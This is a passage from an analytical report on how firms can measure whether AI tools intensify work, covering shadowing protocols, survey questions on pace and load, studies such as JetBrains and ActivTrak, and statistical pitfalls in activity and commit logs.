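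In *AI workers are putting in 100-hour weeks in tech arms race*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted in Mint, Olson and Bobrowsky (2025) wrote that top researchers and executives at the biggest AI labs regularly worked 80 to 100 hours a week. Some start-ups had adopted "996", a schedule from China's technology industry of 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. six days a week, or 72 hours. Fortune (2025) reported that nearly all of the about 80 employees at one of them, Rilla, worked this schedule.

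These hours may have little to do with using AI tools. The companies are racing each other to release better models, which would lead to long hours with or without those tools. Several of the researchers in the Journal's report compared their situation to war. PYMNTS's *100-Hour Workweeks Become the Norm for AI Teams* quotes Madhavi Sewak of Google DeepMind, from the same report, describing "a competition against time". Many of the workers said they chose these hours, but some employers make 996 compulsory or use it to screen applicants, according to KQED's *Hustle Culture is Back in Silicon Valley*. Fortune adds that mass layoffs have put pressure on those who kept their jobs.

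The former OpenAI employee's long hours seem better explained by the AI race than by AI tools. This person now works 50 to 60 hours a week at another AI start-up, except in intense periods before a release. If AI tools were the main cause of long weeks, hours should depend less on the employer and the release schedule. Amin Shali, who left Google in May 2026, described another cause of long hours. He said that Google had moved processors and memory to AI projects, which disrupted other teams' systems, and that engineers often had to work through the night to deal with the problems.

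Managers may still treat AI as a reason to expect more from employees. According to TechSpot, Meta's chief technology officer said that employees should use productivity gains from AI to do more work, and called a request for extra days off "very dumb". By contrast, Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, told his staff that the company has no overtime and no performance targets, according to a transcript obtained by Tencent Technology and described in ChinaTechNews.com's *DeepSeek’s founder says his workers have no KPIs and no overtime* (2026). He also said that employees receive instructions for only half the working day and that the company does few things at once. If this founder's account of his own company is accurate, neither AI tools nor the AI race makes long hours inevitable.

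### A short field protocol

A firm of 200 people could begin by having an observer shadow about twelve of them for two full days each, a few weeks apart, to see both ordinary days and days before a deadline. If some teams are still waiting for an AI tool, the observer should visit them before it arrives. The observer should not be anyone's manager, and the firm should promise not to use the notes to set pay or targets. Otherwise people have a reason to hide the time they save, as Burawoy's machine operators had.

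The twelve people shadowed should include junior staff and people who rarely use AI. Srinivasa Desikan (2026), in *Cognitive Debt and AI Vampires*, argues that the most widely read accounts of AI in software come from the top of the profession and from firms that sell the tools. Willison chooses his own hours and projects, and running four agents wears him out by about 11 in the morning. A junior engineer in San Francisco instead mostly felt grief for a skill he had spent years building. He called himself "basically a proxy to Claude Code" because he passed his manager's instructions on to the AI. The observer should also shadow the specialists who receive other people's AI-assisted work, even if they never use AI themselves.

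| What to record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| When each task starts and stops, and every switch between tasks | How many threads the person keeps open |
| Who would have done the task a year ago, if anyone | Whether scope has widened or the firm is doing new work |
| What the person does while an AI agent runs | Whether waiting time is rest, supervision or more work |
| Prompts during breaks and after hours | Whether AI has added hours, filled pauses or both |
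| Help and corrections for colleagues | Work for which someone else gets the credit |
| Tasks that became shorter or disappeared, and what the person did next | Whether AI freed any time |

Workers can keep a task diary when the observer is away. In *Developers' Experience with Generative AI* (2025), 22 developers documented 445 everyday tasks, 120 of which involved AI. They rated the tasks with AI higher for both cognitive load and productivity. They may have turned to AI for their harder tasks, so a diary should record how difficult each task looks before it starts and how much effort it took. Activity logs can add the hours worked. Tech Times UK's *AI Was Supposed to Make Work Easier* (2026) reports one analysis of this kind, in which AI users had longer workday spans. However, logs don't show why someone was working in the evening.

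Ye's interview questions are a good starting point. She asked people to walk her through their work, then asked what they now attempted that they wouldn't have before, how they divided their time and how they felt at the end of the day. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* has another useful question, about the share of AI-assisted work that no one would have done otherwise. The best time to ask about a task is just after watching it, and again at the end of the week, because the answers may differ. Ye's interviewees spoke of momentum when describing single prompts, but some felt busier and more stretched looking back on their work as a whole.

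Freed time is easy to miss because an observer in the office at six sees only the people who stayed. She should start with tasks that AI has shortened. *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026) draws on three years of interviews and workshops with more than fifty companies, and MIT (2026) describes how such companies used AI. Some used it to speed up near-routine tasks that kept people from more valuable work. Others used it to predict what their own experts would say, which could spare those experts some consultations. When the observer finds a task like this, she can stay with the person whose time was freed for the next hour and note whether he rests, goes home, takes more care over his work or starts something else.

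The observer should also ask which chores people have dropped and which questions no longer reach the experts. A day can become more pleasant without getting shorter, and Anthropic's staff said that 44% of their Claude-assisted work consisted of tasks they wouldn't have enjoyed doing themselves. Their reports of time saved clustered at opposite extremes, and some people spent much longer on tasks when they used Claude, often because they had to clean up its code. An observer who meets only one of these groups will get the wrong impression of the firm. She should keep looking for freed time even if she finds plenty of extra work in the first few days, and record how long she looked, so that finding none counts as some evidence that there was none.

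## Asking workers about pace, load and time saved

An observer who shadows a dozen people can learn what forms extra work takes, but a firm of 200 needs a survey to find out how common each form is. Employees can also report things an observer can't see, such as how tiring the day was. But a badly worded question can lead a firm to record an overloaded week as a large saving of time.

### Questions from the British surveys

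A firm should start with questions that researchers have used for years, so that it can compare its staff with a national workforce. The British Skills and Employment Survey, which began in 1986, is a good source. Every four to seven years, interviewers ask a new sample of workers the same questions in their homes. *Work Intensity in Britain* (Green, Felstead and colleagues) uses three of these questions to measure intensity. Workers say how strongly they agree that "my job requires that I work very hard", how often they work at very high speed, and how often they work to tight deadlines.

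The three questions measure different kinds of pressure. Averaged over the surveys from 2001 to 2017, 50% of managers strongly agreed that their job required very hard work, compared with 33% of people in elementary occupations, such as cleaners. But only 26% of managers worked at very high speed all or almost all the time, compared with 34% of those in elementary occupations. A firm that asked only about speed would conclude that its managers had the easier jobs. Some questions also become less useful when nearly everyone gives the top answer. By 2017, 92% of British teachers strongly agreed that their job required very hard work, so the figure could hardly rise even if the job got harder.

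A fourth question is about discretionary effort, meaning the effort people put in beyond what the job requires. The share of workers who strongly agreed that their job required very hard work rose from 32% in 1992 to 46% in 2017. But the share who said they put in a lot of extra effort stayed at around seven in ten until 2012, and then fell by 7 percentage points in the private sector, to 63%. A firm that asks only how hard people work cannot tell which kind of effort has changed.

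*Is the Job Quality Gender Gap Narrowing?*, by Green, Davies and colleagues, has the newest figures, drawn from interviews with 2,824 people, most of them in 2024. Its index of work intensity, which combines the three questions, rose between 1992 and 2017 and then fell back to its 2006 level. The share of men working at high speed at least three quarters of the time was 21% in 1992, 44% in 2017 and 37% in 2024. AI assistants reached offices late in the period from 2017 to 2024, but the pandemic and the spread of home working came in the same period, so the fall is weak evidence that AI lightened anyone's work. The fall also came too early to reflect the use of AI agents. A firm should still compare itself with the 2024 figures, because the 2017 figures would make its staff look less pressed than they are.

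Comparisons also depend on which answers researchers count. *Work intensification*, Creagh's report for the Trades Union Congress (TUC), Britain's federation of unions, cites a figure of 45% of employees working at very high speed in 2017. Green and Felstead's team, using the same survey, gives 31% for all workers. The 31% counts people who answered "all the time" or "almost all the time", while the 45% also includes those who answered "around three quarters of the time".

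People may also answer a web form differently from an interviewer in their home. In 2024 the researchers ran a web and telephone survey alongside the home interviews to explore this effect, according to WISERD, a Welsh social research institute. *Going Beyond Pay* (Davies and Felstead, 2025) gives figures for the whole United Kingdom that include some online answers. Of these respondents, 37% strongly agreed that their job required very hard work, 37% worked at very high speed at least three quarters of the time, and 50% worked to tight deadlines that often. These figures are a reasonable benchmark for an online staff survey, but the difference between 46% in 2017 and 37% in 2024 may partly reflect the change in survey method.

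### Memory and shifting standards

When staff are asked whether they work harder than they did before AI, their answers depend on memory, so Green and Felstead's team advises against relying on them. The answers can also differ sharply from the trend in repeated surveys. In an August 2022 poll for the TUC, 55% of workers in England and Wales said that work was getting more intense and demanding over time, yet repeated British surveys show intensity falling between 2017 and 2024. The periods don't match exactly, and intensity may have risen for a while before it fell, but someone who saw only the poll would have had no reason to suspect a decline.

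People remember recent events better than distant ones, so questions should cover a short, recent period, such as yesterday or last week. That period may have been unusual, but a firm can reduce this problem by surveying a different quarter of its staff each week for a month.

Repeating a question doesn't help if people change what they mean by the answer. Suppose the analyst thinks of three reports a week as "very high speed" in January. By July she and her colleagues are used to writing five with an AI assistant. She still says, as she did in January, that she works at high speed about half the time, because her standard has risen with her pace.

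Health researchers face the same problem when patients get used to an illness, and they have a partial remedy. In July, they would ask the analyst to rate July and then rate January again. If she now scores January much lower than she did at the time, her standard may have shifted, but she may also be misremembering. A firm can also ask everyone to rate the same short description of a fictional colleague's day in each survey. If staff rate that day as less hectic in July than in January, their standard has shifted. Shifting standards have less effect on answers about countable things, such as how many minutes of rest someone took yesterday.

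### Scales for mental load

Someone can work at a moderate speed and still find the work mentally draining, so a survey also needs a measure of load. The best-known one is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. Right after a task, people rate six factors from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, how poorly they think they performed, effort and frustration. In the original version, they also compare the factors in pairs to show which mattered most, and the researcher uses those choices to weight the ratings. Many researchers now skip this step and take a simple average.

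The firm should look at each rating separately, because the average can stay the same even when AI changes how the work feels. Suppose that when the analyst writes a report by hand, she rates mental demand at 60, physical demand at 10, time pressure at 40, poor performance at 20, effort at 60 and frustration at 20. With an assistant, time pressure rises to 60 and effort falls to 40, but the average is 35 in both cases.

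NASA-TLX also measures one task at a time. If each report becomes a little easier but the analyst writes five instead of three, her score for each report improves even though her day gets harder. A firm can catch this by asking people to rate the whole day, but those ratings rely more on memory than ratings of a task they have just finished.

The intensification of job demands scale, published by Bettina Kubicek, Matea Paškvan and Christian Korunka in 2015, has 19 statements about rising demands in five areas: the pace of work, planning one's own work, planning one's career, acquiring new knowledge and acquiring new skills. The items on knowledge and skills are useful for studying AI, since people who have to master a new tool every few months may be under strain even if their deadlines haven't changed. But the statements describe changes, such as having enough time for one's tasks less and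 less often, so the answers depend on memory. To avoid this, a firm can ask how demanding each area is now.

### What "hours saved" measures

Most surveys about AI at work include a question on time saved. Bick, Blandin and Deming, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, ask people who used AI for their job in the previous week how many more hours they would have needed to do the same amount of work without it. The FRED Blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis reports that, by this measure, AI saved 1.6% of American work hours in 2024 and 2.2% in 2026. In response to a similar question in the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), a quarter of recent users estimated that they saved less than an hour, and 31% estimated one to two hours.

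The problem is that the comparison is with doing this week's work by hand, not with the length of the week before AI. In the earlier example, an employee did 10 tasks of four hours each until AI cut each task to three hours.

| Tasks per week now | Hours she works | Change from her old 40-hour week | Hours she would report as saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 10 fewer | 10 |
| 12 | 36 | 4 fewer | 12 |
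| 14 | 42 | 2 more | 14 |

With 14 tasks she works longer than she ever did, yet she can truthfully report the largest saving, because those tasks would have taken her 56 hours by hand. Her apparent saving grows as she accepts extra work. The question is a fair way to estimate how much faster AI makes people, if they can judge it, but it doesn't show whether they have more time.

Workers may also misjudge how much time AI saves them. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova et al., 2026) cites a randomized trial in which developers believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

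In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, a study for the Bank of Korea, Suh and Oh (2026) avoid part of the problem by asking about time and output separately. In May and June 2025 they surveyed 5,512 Korean workers, who reported their total weekly hours and the hours they actually worked, excluding breaks and idle time. For each of their main tasks, respondents said how AI had changed the time they spent on it each week. They also rated their current output against a pre-AI baseline of 100.

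Workers who had used AI in the previous week spent 3.8% less time working, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. The correlation between time saved and change in output was 0.008, so people who saved more time did not produce more. Suh and Oh conclude that workers took the gain mainly as on-the-job leisure, which rose by 1.3 percentage points as a share of their time at work. This is some of the best survey evidence that AI can make work less intense. Satisfaction also rose more among people who saved more time, even after allowing for changes in output.

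If people had stayed at work as long as before, a 3.8% cut in working time should have freed around three percentage points of the day, but leisure accounts for less than half of that. The rest may have gone into shorter days or into tasks that respondents didn't list. Oddly, 36% of users said their output had fallen. Suh and Oh attribute this partly to inexperience with AI, but some people may have found the question hard to answer. Few of these workers would have been running AI agents in the spring of 2025.

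In their results, the task on which a user saved the most time accounted for about 70% of that user's total saving. People can probably remember how long one familiar task takes more accurately than they can add up an entire week, so a firm should ask each worker about the task on which they save the most time.

Time saved on one stage of a job can also create work at the next. In *AI in Science* (Codreanu and colleagues, September 2026), a survey of 637 American and British scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, respondents estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. A longer backlog adds to the workload of scientists who feel obliged to test every idea, but it doesn't by itself mean that anyone works harder.

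### The JetBrains study

Agarwal and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that time saved and mental load are different. In the summer of 2026, they studied JetBrains, a company of about 2,600 people that makes programming tools. An anonymous survey was answered by 412 employees, and company records covered five weeks of AI use and commits by 404 engineers. The researchers could not link the survey to the records, so they don't know whether the most tired people were also the heaviest AI users.

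Technical staff who rated a coding agent said in 91% of cases that it had saved them time that week, with a median saving of 10 hours. On cognitive load, 51% said the agent had lowered it and 31% said it had raised it. One respondent wrote, "I do more, but my brain gets much more tired". Hours saved had a correlation of 0.57 with people's ratings of their overall productivity, but only 0.11 with their ratings of cognitive load. A manager could therefore learn almost nothing from hours saved about which engineers were under strain.

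More people felt relief than strain, which counts against the view that agents generally make work harder. But the rating comes from a single question, and people had to judge the change themselves. It's also unclear whether they were thinking of a typical task or the whole day. Someone who finds each task easier but does twice as many could truthfully give either answer.

Respondents also said, in 58% of the ratings, that agents led them to do work they would otherwise have skipped. Forty-four respondents described such work. About a third of the descriptions involved unfamiliar code or technologies, and a quarter involved jobs they would have put off or handed to someone else. Others had built prototypes and internal tools. Only one person said the work would have happened anyway, but more slowly.

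People who reported such extra work said they saved a median of 12 hours in the past week, compared with 4 hours for the rest. Given the table above, we would expect this gap if the first group counted the time the extra work would have taken by hand. However, that group also used agents for more kinds of work, and Agarwal and colleagues could not separate the two effects.

JetBrains's records show why a firm shouldn't use spending on AI as a shortcut. AI companies charge by the token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes, and some employers treat an engineer's token count as a sign of productivity. At JetBrains, an engineer's weekly tokens rose roughly in proportion to commits to the power of 0.26, so a week with twice the usual commits used about 1.2 times the usual tokens. A week with twice the usual tokens had only about 10% more commits.

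Token use differed far more between light and heavy users than their output did. Agarwal and colleagues sorted the weeks into five groups by number of commits. Within each group, a week at the 90th percentile of token use consumed 39 to 240 times as many tokens as one at the 10th. Up to two fifths of all tokens did not vary with the week's commits. Some of these probably went to research and planning, and some to failed attempts.

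Token counts are no better as a measure of effort. Most of the tokens were background material that the software resent to the model at every step, so a long session uses many tokens whether or not the engineer is concentrating.

JetBrains is an unusual employer because it sells AI coding tools and some of its staff may have been testing them. Only about 16% of employees answered the survey. But the company invited sceptics to take part, and the share of respondents who used none of its AI tools, 3%, was similar to that in the rest of the workforce.

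### Lighter workloads and demanding supervision

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers who use coding agents about their experience over the past month. Of these, 83% said that agents had reduced their workload, and 72% said that tasks took less mental effort. But 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. The hardest were reviewing code they had not written, keeping track of changes across files and agents, and not knowing whether the output was correct.

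Half of all respondents said both that agents had reduced their workload and that supervising them was this demanding. That is close to the 52% (83% of 63%) expected if the two answers were unrelated. Most people with a lighter workload evidently still found supervision demanding, but the overlap doesn't show that one led to the other.

The ratings also don't show that work became more intense. Wu and colleagues did not ask how demanding it had been to write the same code by hand, and programmers found it hard to review other people's code long before AI. If supervising agents rates 7 out of 10 for difficulty and the programming it replaced rated 8, the job has become easier. A firm that wants to know whether work has intensified should ask workers about the load of their whole day, before and after it introduces agents.

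*The Fast and Spurious* (Afroz, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 415 software practitioners. Of those who used AI often, 69% called their workload manageable, compared with 55% of those who used it less. But almost the same share of each group felt exhausted (65% of frequent users and 63% of the others). Frequent users may have had easier jobs to begin with, so the difference in workload may have nothing to do with AI. Still, someone who asked only about workload would have expected frequent users to be less exhausted.

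Survey fraud is another risk, especially when researchers pay strangers to answer. Wu and colleagues received 583 submissions and discarded 380 because they were incomplete, duplicated, suspiciously quick or otherwise doubtful. One discarded answer, apparently written by AI, began, "A strong survey response would be:". Impostors are less likely when a firm surveys its own staff. Busy employees may also let an AI assistant fill in a long form, but they have little reason to do so if the survey is only ten short questions.

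### Work passed to colleagues

When one person saves time by sending out a poor AI draft, someone else has to fix it. Suppose an analyst saves two hours by not checking an AI-drafted report, and four colleagues each spend half an hour working out what it means. She reports saving two hours, but the firm has saved nothing. Researchers call such material "workslop", a term from Niederhoffer and colleagues' *AI-Generated "Workslop" Is Destroying Productivity* (2025). In their survey of 1,150 American employees, 40% had received some in the past month, and each case took nearly two hours to deal with. BetterUp, which sells coaching to employers, carried out the research with Stanford University's Social Media Lab.

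At JetBrains, 55% of the 299 people who answered the question had handled material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated, and they spent a mean of 1.6 hours a week on it. Among team leads, the share was 73%. A firm that surveyed only the people who use AI most would miss some of the time spent by colleagues who receive their work. The 1.6-hour figure needs care because staff can be wrong about what an AI wrote, and they would have spent some time reading a colleague's document anyway. Technical respondents spent a median of one hour a week reading such material and zero hours reworking it. It is better to ask how much time people spent correcting or clarifying AI-assisted work than how long they spent on it altogether.

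Companies that sell workplace products have published many polls on these subjects. Hubstaff, which sells time-tracking software, commissioned a poll of 1,068 Americans with full-time computer-based jobs in October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Computer-Based U.S. Workers Report Higher Work Demands After AI Use* (2026), 46% of AI users said their employer expected them to handle more since they began using AI, and 5% said expectations had fallen. But of the respondents who had saved time, 39% said they used it to finish work earlier and only 26% to take on additional tasks. Hubstaff did not weight the answers to match the workforce, but the poll still shows that expectations and actual use of time can differ, so a survey should ask about both.

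A poll by Jabra, which makes headsets and conferencing equipment, is less informative. Tilo (2026), in *AI broadens work rather than reducing it, study finds*, reports that 85% of more than 6,000 office workers did more of at least one type of work than a year earlier, while 35% said some part of their work had shrunk. Someone who rates several types of work has several chances to say "more", and someone who spends longer on planning may spend less time on something else. Without a question about total hours or effort, the 85% figure doesn't show that anyone's overall workload grew, or that AI was the cause.

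### A model set of questions

The ten questions below should take about five minutes. The first six don't mention AI, so a firm can ask them before introducing an AI tool and repeat them afterwards. They should stay at the start of the form, because people who have just been thinking about AI may credit or blame it for everything else they report.

| Question | Answers | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
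| 1. How many hours did you work last week, including unpaid time, evenings and weekends? | Number of hours | Hours, separately from intensity |
| 2. How often does your work involve working at very high speed? | Seven choices from "never" to "all the time" | Pace |
| 3. How often does your work involve working to tight deadlines? | The same seven choices | Time pressure |
| 4. Do you agree that your job requires you to work very hard? | "Strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" | Required effort |
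| 5. How much effort do you put into your job beyond what it requires? | "A lot", "some", "only a little" or "none" | Discretionary effort |
| 6. How mentally demanding was your last full working day? | 0 to 100 | Cognitive load |
| 7. Think of the regular task that AI has changed most. How long did it take last time, and how long did it take before you used AI? | Minutes for each | Change in time per task |
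| 8. If AI saved you time last week, what did you mostly do with it? | Finished earlier, rested, took more care, did more of the same work, did new kinds of work, helped others, or saved no time | Where the time went |
| 9. How many hours last week did you spend on work that you would not have done at all without AI? | Number of hours | New work |
| 10. How many hours last week did you spend correcting or clarifying colleagues' AI-assisted work? | Number of hours | Work passed on by others |

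Everyone should answer questions 1 to 6 and question 10, including people who never use AI. The firm should use the same wording, question order and web form each time, and choose its cut-offs before it sees the results. It could survey staff twice before the tool arrives, to see how much answers vary without it, and again three, six and twelve months after it arrives.

Small firms also need to allow for chance, because few people answer their surveys. Suppose 100 people answer before the tool arrives and a different 100 answer afterwards, and about 40% report working at very high speed. The margin of error on the change is then about 14 percentage points either way, so the firm could easily miss a fall like the one among British men between 2017 and 2024. If the same 100 people answer both times and their two answers correlate at 0.6, the margin shrinks to about 9 points. Their answers can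 be matched without names if each employee chooses a private code and uses it in every survey. An outside body should hold the answers so that managers cannot use them to set targets.

Firms need several answers together to identify intensification. If pace and mental demand go up while hours stay the same, people are probably working more intensely. If the regular task in question 7 has become much quicker but hours and pace haven't changed, questions 8 to 10 should help show where the time went. If people say they rested or went home, question 1 or question 6 should show a fall. If neither does, the firm should doubt the reported saving before it doubts the staff, because they may have compared the task with a slower version than they ever did.

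## Reading activity logs for hours, pace and switching

A firm can use activity logs to check some of what people report in a survey. If an analyst says that AI lets her finish earlier, the last activity on her computer should come earlier too. Logs don't rely on memory, and they cover every working day. But software records only events, such as a keystroke or a saved file, so the firm has to infer hours and effort from them. AI tools change how many events an hour of work produces, so a measure that worked well before the firm adopted them can mislead afterwards.

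### What logs can measure

| Measure | What it stands for | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Workday span: time from the first to the last recorded activity | Length of the day | Includes lunch, errands and commuting, and misses work away from the computer |
| Active time: time spent using the computer for work | Hours worked | Misses phone calls, paper and thinking |
| After-hours share: the part of active time outside scheduled hours | Work spreading into evenings and weekends | Depends on whether the schedule in the system is right |
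| Switches per hour | Divided attention | Usually counts changes of application, which may not be changes of task |
| Uninterrupted focus: average time before a switch or message | Concentration | A long session may mean that someone is absorbed or that she is stuck |
| Parallel sessions: AI chats or agents open at once | Number of tasks a person is juggling | Sessions stay open after the person has stopped paying attention |

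A single event can distort a span. If the analyst works from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. and sends one prompt at 10 p.m., her span grows from 9 hours to 13, although she did only a minute of extra work.

Span and active time can also move in opposite directions. ActivTrak (2026), a company that sells employee-monitoring software, analysed three years of records from 163,638 employees. Between 2023 and 2025, the average span fell by 9 minutes to 8 hours 44 minutes, while time in work-related applications and websites rose by 19 minutes to 6 hours 36 minutes. The rest of the span shrank by 28 minutes. Some of that may be lost breaks, which would be intensification, but some may be phone calls and meetings that moved onto the computer. Employees who split a day between home and office had the longest spans, at 9 hours 45 minutes, but the least productive time, probably because their spans included travel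 between the two.

The number of switches in a log depends heavily on how a switch is defined. In ActivTrak's figures for 2026, most groups of workers switch around once an hour. Yet its annual report also quotes Microsoft data in which meetings, emails and notifications interrupt employees every two minutes. If an engineer moves among five agents in one terminal window, each working on a different problem, the log may show no change of application. Averages can also mislead. Microsoft found that messages, meetings and application switching all peak at around 11 a.m., so someone who adds two quiet hours in the evening lowers her average switches per hour even though her morning is no calmer.

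### ActivTrak's comparison of AI users and non-users

ActivTrak's widely reported *AI Users Have Workdays Up to 90 Minutes Longer Than Non-Users* (2026) covers 9,140 employees at 467 companies from 1 April to 25 September 2026. Workday spans averaged 7.6 hours for people who didn't use AI and between 8.4 and 9.1 hours for those who did. Sugue (2026) reports in *AI use lengthens workdays by up to 90 minutes, study* that light users spent less than 10 minutes a day on AI, regular users 10 to 45 minutes, and heavy users more than 45 minutes in at least five sessions.

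Heavy users switched applications 1.1 times an hour, compared with 0.95 for non-users. Their focus sessions averaged 37.8 minutes, against 48.2 for light users. They spent 3% of their time in formal meetings, while non-users spent 5%.

ActivTrak sells tools for measuring AI's effect on work, so it benefits if employers conclude from such findings that they need to watch AI use more closely. This commercial interest doesn't make the figures wrong. Altemus (2026), in *Moving Beyond the Hype*, describes another ActivTrak analysis, which followed 120,620 users and found that few had built AI deeply into their workflow. Elsewhere, Altemus invites readers to sign up for the company's software and promotes a dashboard for tracking AI adoption.

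Some journalists also overinterpret the figures. In *Employees Who Use AI End Up Working Vastly More Time Per Day*, Wilkins (2026) calls the span an "active workday" and writes that AI users work up to 90 minutes more, but the extra time could include longer breaks.

The comparison also cannot show that AI lengthened anyone's day. As Tech Times UK points out, people who already work long days may be more likely to adopt AI. The definition of a heavy user makes this problem worse. If two people both use AI for five minutes in every hour, the one who works seven hours reaches 35 minutes and counts as a regular user, while the one who works ten hours reaches 50 minutes and can count as a heavy user. Heavy users would then have longer days even if AI had no effect on hours. A firm can avoid this by grouping people by their AI minutes per hour worked, or by how much they used AI in an earlier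 month.

The non-users may also be the unusual group. The 2025 average workday for all employees in ActivTrak's annual report falls within the AI users' range of 8.4 to 9.1 hours, but is more than an hour longer than the non-users' 7.6 hours. Now that most office workers have tried AI, those who haven't may often be part-timers or people who do much of their work away from a computer. This could help explain why the gap was much smaller a year earlier, when ActivTrak (2025) found that AI users' workdays were only 8 minutes longer. The samples differ, so the comparison is rough.

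Heavy users worked 18 minutes a day more than non-users outside scheduled hours, but the after-hours share was almost the same in both groups (32.3% and 31.9%). AI use therefore doesn't seem to have moved a larger part of the day into the evening. Both shares are surprisingly high. If they refer to the span, even non-users were working almost two and a half hours a day outside their schedules, probably because many schedules in the system were out of date or didn't reflect flexible hours.

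On the same assumption, the 18 extra minutes imply that a heavy user's day lasted about 8.4 hours, at the bottom of the range for AI users. Light or regular users would then have had the longest days, which is hard to explain if AI itself lengthens the workday. ActivTrak also counts weekend work as after-hours only if it lasts less than two hours, because a longer session may belong to a regular weekend schedule. Someone whose Saturday work grows from 90 minutes to three hours would therefore appear to have stopped working after hours.

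Switching varied more with how people reached the AI tool than with how much they used it. People whose main application had AI built in switched 0.6 times an hour, less than non-users did, while those who used AI in a browser switched between 1.7 and 4.2 times an hour. Part of this difference arises because going to a separate AI window counts as a switch. Software engineers also tended to have built-in tools, while operations managers tended to use the browser, and their work coordinating other people involves a lot of switching with or without AI.

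### ActivTrak's before-and-after study

ActivTrak's annual report, published in early 2026, includes a study that followed 10,584 users at 376 companies for 180 days before and after they adopted AI. Time spent on email rose by 104%, on chat and messaging by 145%, and on business management tools by 94%. Time spent did not fall in any category, and the company concluded that "AI does not reduce workloads". Fortune (2026) repeated this and reported that AI had not saved time in any category.

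The increases ActivTrak reports, from 27% to 346% across all the categories of work it measured, are implausibly large. If those categories covered most of the day, even a 27% increase would turn six and a half productive hours into more than eight. But in the report's main sample, productive time rose by only 5% between 2023 and 2025, while the share of employees using AI rose from 53% to 80%. Collaboration, which includes chat according to the report's glossary, also rose by only 5%.

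Some users may have been new to their jobs, or had only recently received the monitoring software, during the first 180 days. In that case, their recorded activity would have grown with or without AI. A comparison group of similar people who hadn't adopted AI would have shown this, but ActivTrak reports none for these figures.

Other results in the same report suggest lighter work. AI users had 9% more days than non-users within the range of productive hours that ActivTrak considers healthy, and the share of all employees working well above their employer's target fell from 12% to 7%. Like the headline finding, these results come from comparisons that can't isolate AI's effect.

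### Why busier logs make days look longer

Logs with few events a day, such as commits, have a statistical problem that has nothing to do with who adopts AI. Suppose a programmer always works eight hours and saves her work at n random moments. Those moments divide her day into n + 1 gaps, each with an average length of 8/(n + 1) hours. The measured span leaves out the gap before the first event and the gap after the last one, so it contains only n − 1 gaps:

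expected span = 8(n − 1)/(n + 1)

| Events per day | Expected span | Working time missed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.0 hours | 4.0 hours |
| 6 | 5.7 hours | 2.3 hours |
| 12 | 6.8 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 50 | 7.7 hours | 0.3 hours |
| 100 | 7.8 hours | 0.2 hours |

If an AI assistant helps a developer make six commits a day instead of three, the measured span from her first commit to her last grows by an hour and 43 minutes, even though she works as long as before. The effect shrinks as events become more frequent, and going from 50 to 100 events adds only about nine minutes. ActivTrak's software records activity throughout the day, so this effect explains little of the gap between AI users and non-users.

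A count of days with any evening activity has the same flaw. If each commit has a 5% chance of falling in the evening, someone who makes three a day will have evening activity on 14% of days, and someone who makes six will have it on 26%. The share of commits made in the evening is 5% in both cases, so it is the better measure.

For a day with n events, a firm can correct the span by multiplying it by (n + 1)/(n − 1). With three events, this doubles the average from 4 hours to the true 8. The corrected figure for a single three-event day still has a standard deviation of about 3.6 hours, which falls to 0.8 hours when the firm averages 20 days. The formula also assumes that events are spread randomly, but real commits often come in bursts. Counting each burst as one event only partly fixes this.

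Commit times are more reliable for finding a group's usual hours. *Do Programmers Work at Night or During the Weekend?* (2018) compared commits with chat logs at one company. The two were strongly correlated (0.74), and the working day inferred from commits started only 15 minutes later than the one inferred from chat. But a commit's timestamp doesn't show how long someone worked on the change, and a wrong time zone can make afternoon work look like late-night work.

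*The standard coder* (2019) tries to estimate the working time missing from commit logs. It builds a statistical model of each developer's habits. The model gives less weight to hours when that person rarely works and treats a run of commits a few minutes apart as sustained coding. Treating such runs as sustained coding was reasonable when a person wrote every commit, but an AI agent can now produce the same run while its user isn't working.

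### Activity while nobody is present

Peng, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents*, followed one developer through two 28-day periods, each with a different coding agent and AI model. The median time between the first and last commit of the day was 6.6 hours in the first period and 12.4 hours in the second. Peng and colleagues warn that agent sessions often ran unattended, so this span reflects when work was happening, not how long the developer was present.

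The developer also made more commits in the second period, 367 compared with 246. If commits were spread evenly and randomly over the 28 days, the formula above predicts that the extra ones would lengthen the span by only about 8%, but it grew by 88%. Most of the growth must therefore have come from longer hours, unattended agents or both, and commit times alone can't show which.

Peng and colleagues present their log indicators as an alternative to questionnaires such as NASA-TLX that avoids errors of memory. Some of the indicators suggest a more frustrating month. In the second period, 70% of commits belonged to runs of three or more consecutive repairs, up from 35%. But the developer may have struggled with those repairs or left them to the agent, and a questionnaire would have helped show which.

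An engineer with five agent sessions open at once may be switching among five problems, or she may have forgotten to close four of the sessions. A firm should count how many sessions she typed a message in within the same half hour. This measures how many problems she dealt with, though it misses any session she only watched.

### Better measures of presence

The simplest correction is to count only events that a person has to produce, such as typing a prompt, writing to a colleague or approving a change by hand, and to exclude scheduled messages and automatic approvals. The firm can't rely on account names to tell these apart, because many agents save their work under the name of the person who started them.

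Human events still become more frequent when people start prompting, so the firm also needs a measure that doesn't depend on the number of events. Software can check every ten minutes whether someone has used the keyboard or mouse in the past minute, which gives 48 checks in an eight-hour day, with or without AI. The proportion of checks recorded as "yes" estimates time at the computer, and a lone prompt at ten in the evening adds at most one "yes". This method misses people who are reading or watching an agent without using the keyboard or mouse.

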